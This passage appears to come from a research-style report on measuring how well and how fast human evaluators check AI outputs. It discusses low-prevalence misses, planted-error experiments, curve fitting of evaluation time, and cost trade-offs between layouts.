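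These experiments used pictures, shapes or single letters. There is less evidence for text, and it comes mainly from emails. When people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed if they made up 1% of the messages than if they made up 5% or 20%. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) also found that the rarity of phishing emails can influence how people classify messages. But detection was close to chance in all of its experiments, so the effect of rarity is hard to separate from the difficulty of the task.

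Work on longer texts suggests that people miss many errors. *One note in three* (2026), an analysis of AI-written clinical notes, cites a comparison in which unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, and the comparison did not vary how common errors were, so it can't show whether people missed errors because they were rare. Evaluators probably miss rare false claims in long AI answers for the same reason that people miss rare targets in images, but this has not been proven.

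If so, evaluators will miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improve, though the total number they miss can still fall. If a system's error rate drops from 10% to 1% while the evaluator's miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, unnoticed errors fall from 2% of all claims to 0.5%.

Ranking would then also affect how alert the evaluator is. In the earlier example of a good ranking, 15% of the first 60 claims are false, so errors there are common enough to keep the evaluator alert. Fewer than 2% of the other 180 claims are false, so an evaluator who goes on to read them may miss the few errors they contain.

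*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much of the research has found the effect hard to reduce, but some changes to the task help. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The labellers also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the rest, and got feedback on them. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images with known answers showed such cells than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

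An evaluation of AI text could copy both methods. A program would mix in claims whose truth is already known, half of them false, and show the right answer after the evaluator rates each one. The evaluator would rate how likely every claim is to be false and take a second look at any rated above, say, 20%. The planted claims need labels that the evaluator can't see, so that the program can remove them all before anyone uses the report.

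## Testing whether a layout makes evaluation faster and more accurate

Developers can also use planted errors to test a layout. If evaluators find more of them, or find as many in less time, the layout helps with outputs of that length. To learn whether it will also help with much longer outputs, a developer has to vary the length and measure how evaluation time grows with it.

### An experiment with five lengths

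Suppose an AI agent issues refunds and keeps a list with one entry per refund. A company wants to know whether evaluators would work better with the list sorted by customer number than with the list in order of issue. It could test this as follows:

1. Fix the question. Every trial asks the same kind of thing, such as "Did the agent refund customer 3172 the $84 we owed?"
2. Prepare lists of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 entries, and have a program put each list into both layouts.
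3. Plant an error in half of the lists, either a wrong amount or a missing refund, and leave the others correct. Spread the relevant entries evenly from top to bottom.
4. Show each evaluator a given list in only one layout, because they might remember the answer. Vary the order of layouts and lengths between evaluators, so that practice doesn't favour one of them.
5. Record the time to a verdict, the verdict itself and the entry it is based on.
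6. Count a miss when an evaluator accepts a faulty refund, and a false alarm when they reject a correct one.

Every evaluator judges 20 lists, one faulty and one correct at each length in each layout. This takes about an hour at most if evaluators spend two seconds per entry in the unsorted lists and ten seconds per halving step in the sorted ones.

If evaluators can search for text at work, they should be able to in the test too. Searching for "3172" may find the entry within seconds in either layout, in which case sorting doesn't help.

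The lists should differ only in length. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) did this in a test of AI systems by making the shorter tables from the first rows of a long one. A company with several long lists could do the same without showing any evaluator the same entries twice.

The number of errors should not grow with the length either. Suppose the question is whether any refund is wrong, and the company plants one error for every 25 entries. An evaluator who reads in order and stops at the first error makes 13 checks on average in a list of 25 entries and about 24 in a list of 400. The time hardly grows, even though the evaluator is searching linearly.

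### Telling the two curves apart

The table shows how long the evaluator would take to read every entry, at two seconds each, and to find one entry by halving, at ten seconds per step.

| Entries | Reading every entry (seconds) | Halving (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 46 |
| 50 | 100 | 56 |
| 100 | 200 | 66 |
| 200 | 400 | 76 |
| 400 | 800 | 86 |

With 25 entries the two methods take about the same time, but with 400 entries reading takes nine times as long.

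The reading times apply when the refund is missing. *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* explains that each extra item in a linear search adds half as much time on average when the target is present as when it is absent. The company should therefore analyse the two cases separately.

It can then fit two formulas to each evaluator's times:

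T = a + bn

T = a + b log₂ n

In both formulas, a is the time that does not depend on length. In the first, b is the time each extra entry adds, and in the second it is the time each doubling of the length adds. A spreadsheet can find the values of a and b that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Both formulas have two constants, so neither is more flexible than the other.

A narrow range of list lengths can't distinguish a linear formula from a logarithmic one, because a short piece of a logarithmic curve is almost straight. If an evaluator takes exactly two seconds per entry on lists of 25, 35 and 50 entries, the best-fitting logarithmic curve is within three seconds of every time. People's times vary by more than that from one list to the next. Over the full range from 25 to 400 entries, the best-fitting logarithmic curve is off by as much as 130 seconds and gives a time of minus 50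 seconds for the shortest list.

Showing that times are truly logarithmic is harder, because a straight line fits the halving times in the table to within eight seconds over the full range. Predicting the time for a new length is a stricter test than fitting the lengths already measured. Shang, Yeh and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Category-Based Attention Facilitates Memory Search*, in which 40 people memorised between 1 and 16 objects and then judged whether pictures showed one of them. They fitted a linear and a logarithmic formula to the times for up to eight objects, then used each to predict the time for 16. The logarithmic prediction was significantly closer.

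The same method works for the refund lists. The table shows what each formula predicts for 400 entries when fitted to the four shorter lengths.

| Evaluator's method | Straight line predicts | Logarithmic curve predicts | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every entry | 800 seconds | 475 seconds | 800 seconds |
| Halving | 110 seconds | 86 seconds | 86 seconds |

The predictions for halving differ by only 24 seconds, so the company may need several trials per person or a longer sorted list to tell them apart. For 1,600 entries, a line fitted to all five lengths predicts 206 seconds, while the logarithmic curve predicts 106.

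If the company never expects lists of more than 400 entries, it doesn't need to know which formula is right. A layout that lets evaluators finish in about a minute and a half is good enough either way.

The company should fit the formulas separately for each person, because some may use the order while others ignore it. In *Studying visual search without an eye tracker*, Matzen, Stites and Gastelum (2021) had people compare an inspector's checklist of 36 numbered seals with a facility's shuffled inventory. In one condition the checklist was in numerical order, so people could have picked a seal from the inventory and quickly found it in the checklist. Only four of the 15 people in each of two experiments used the order. Most took each seal on the checklist and looked for it in the shuffled inventory, which was slower.

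If four of 15 evaluators halved the refund list and the other 11 read all of it, the average time for 400 entries would be 610 seconds. That wouldn't be a typical time for either group, and a researcher who saw only the average would miss that training might help the 11 who read the whole list.

Matzen and colleagues found that search times rose roughly linearly as the number of places to look went from 1 to 9 to 36, and about twice as steeply when the seal was missing. However, each of these numbers came from a different layout, including one that used colours to show which column to search. The results therefore show that search times differed between layouts, but not how they would grow with longer lists in any one layout.

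The fitted constants don't show how people search. *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search* warns that b is not a valid estimate of the time needed to process one item, because real searches break the assumptions of the simple linear model. For example, people may look at an item twice. As with Hick's lamps, a logarithmic curve doesn't prove halving. Ng, Lleras and Buetti (2018) discuss searches in which times grew logarithmically, and describe the explanation that people process all the items in parallel.

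### What recent studies have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the time people need to evaluate an AI output grows with its length. The time such a study would take may be one reason. At 30 seconds per claim, each participant would need six and a half hours to evaluate reports of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 claims once.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, but they measured accuracy and not time. They asked 24 people whether 15 AI answers to reasoning questions were correct. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of them. The table shows the estimated probability of a correct verdict.

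| Answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 72% | 81% | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be best for noticing errors. The evidence is weak because each question had only one answer, so the length groups also contained different questions. Each group had just over two wrong answers on average, so one unusually obvious error could have produced the peak at medium length. Even the longest answer takes under 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so the results provide little evidence about long reports.

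*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) varied the length of the source instead. People answered questions about short or long videos, some with an AI assistant. When the assistant was deceptive, people with short videos took 1.5% longer than those without an assistant, but people with long videos took 24.1% less time. The paper suggests that some participants became suspicious and checked the answers. Fewer people with long videos seem to have done so, perhaps because checking a long video takes longer.

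In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent logs, one in an ordinary display and one in a new display with timelines and separate views of the agent's actions and files. People took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with the ordinary one. They also answered more questions correctly with the new display (93% compared with 80%), so they don't seem to have gained speed by being careless. One participant scored only 50% with the ordinary display, and without that score the average for that display would have been about 84%. The result supports the new display for logs like these two, but the study didn't compare logs of different lengths, so it gives no reason to expect the same percentage saving for a log ten times as long.

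### How results can mislead

A layout can look better than it is for several reasons, most of which leave signs in the results.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Evaluators skip text | Time per item falls in longer outputs, and misses rise |
| Errors are much more common than in real use | Misses rise when the developer repeats the test with rarer errors |
| Practice | Times for the same length fall from early trials to late ones |
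| Reformatting has introduced errors | Evaluators report errors that nobody planted |
| The times leave out learning | The first trials are slow, or evaluators train before timing begins |
| The developer takes preference for performance | Ratings or confidence rise, but accuracy does not |

Skipping is hard to detect outside an experiment because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. They may have been skipping code, or automated reviewers may have left them less to comment on. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is evidence against a large rise in missed serious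 errors.

A program can record which items an evaluator skips by hiding each one until the evaluator points at it with the mouse. When Matzen and colleagues did this, people took 18.7 seconds per item instead of 10.6, though their accuracy did not change significantly. A developer should therefore use this method separately from the test of normal speed.

Testing a layout at a realistic error rate takes many judgments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, a developer needs about 200 errors in each layout. Forty evaluators would provide that many in the refund experiment, where half of the lists have an error. If only 2% of the claims in a report are false, evaluators would have to judge 10,000 claims in each layout. Researchers therefore use higher error rates. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30% of the answers had errors. Zhou and colleagues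 made nine of ten solutions wrong because they feared that a balanced set of 18 would tire their participants. Since people probably miss more errors when errors are rare, a developer should follow the main test with a smaller one at a realistic rate.

Participants may also put in more effort than evaluators do at work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, many participants did the agent's task themselves to check its result. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

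A language model that rewrites an output into a new layout can change its content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit a document and then reverse the edit. In one task, the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again in date order. Across 52 kinds of document, the three best models preserved between 94.2% and 96.8% of the content after one round trip. Splitting, merging and classifying were harder than local edits. The best models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so a developer who only counted the items would not notice the changes.

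Newer models probably do better. Within OpenAI's GPT family, the score after ten round trips rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between models released 16 months apart. But even a few changes would distort an experiment if they were more frequent in longer outputs. Hoang found such a pattern when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to filter tables of flights and retype the matching rows. Its answers were fully correct in 83% of tests with five-row tables and 6% with 100-row tables. When the model only chose the filter and a program delivered the rows, the answers were correct in all 93 tests.

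The developer can number the items and ask the AI system only for their new order or headings, so that it doesn't have to retype them. A program can then move the original text and check that every item appears once, word for word.

Learning a layout takes time. Zhao and colleagues gave participants five minutes to explore before the questions and told them where to look for the relevant information. If the layout saves 55 seconds per question, an evaluator makes up those five minutes by the sixth question. An evaluator with only three questions would finish sooner with the display they already know.

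People's impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people AI answers with explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, so a developer who asked which version people trusted most would have chosen the longest.

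### When a layout saves time but increases misses

Suppose a company tests two layouts on reports that contain four errors on average. With the old layout, evaluators take 60 minutes and miss 10% of the errors. With the new one, they take 30 minutes and miss 20%. False alarms are equally common with both layouts, and an evaluator costs $60 an hour.

The new layout saves $30 per report, but evaluators miss an average of 0.8 errors per report instead of 0.4. It is therefore cheaper if a missed error costs less than $30/0.4 = $75. If the reports are internal summaries and a missed error costs $20 to fix later, the company should use the new layout. If they contain prices for contracts and a missed error costs $500, it should keep the old one, unless it spends the saved time on a second evaluation.

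| | Old layout | New layout | New layout, two evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total working time | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Errors missed per report | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Total cost at $20 per missed error | $68 | $46 | $63 |
| Total cost at $500 per missed error | $260 | $430 | $140 |

The last column assumes that the company follows up an error if either evaluator reports it, and that the evaluators' misses are independent, so both miss only 4% of the errors. If the second evaluator instead catches only half of the errors the first one missed, the pair misses 10%, the same as one evaluator with the old layout. The company should therefore test pairs of evaluators, and count their false alarms, before relying on them for the contracts.
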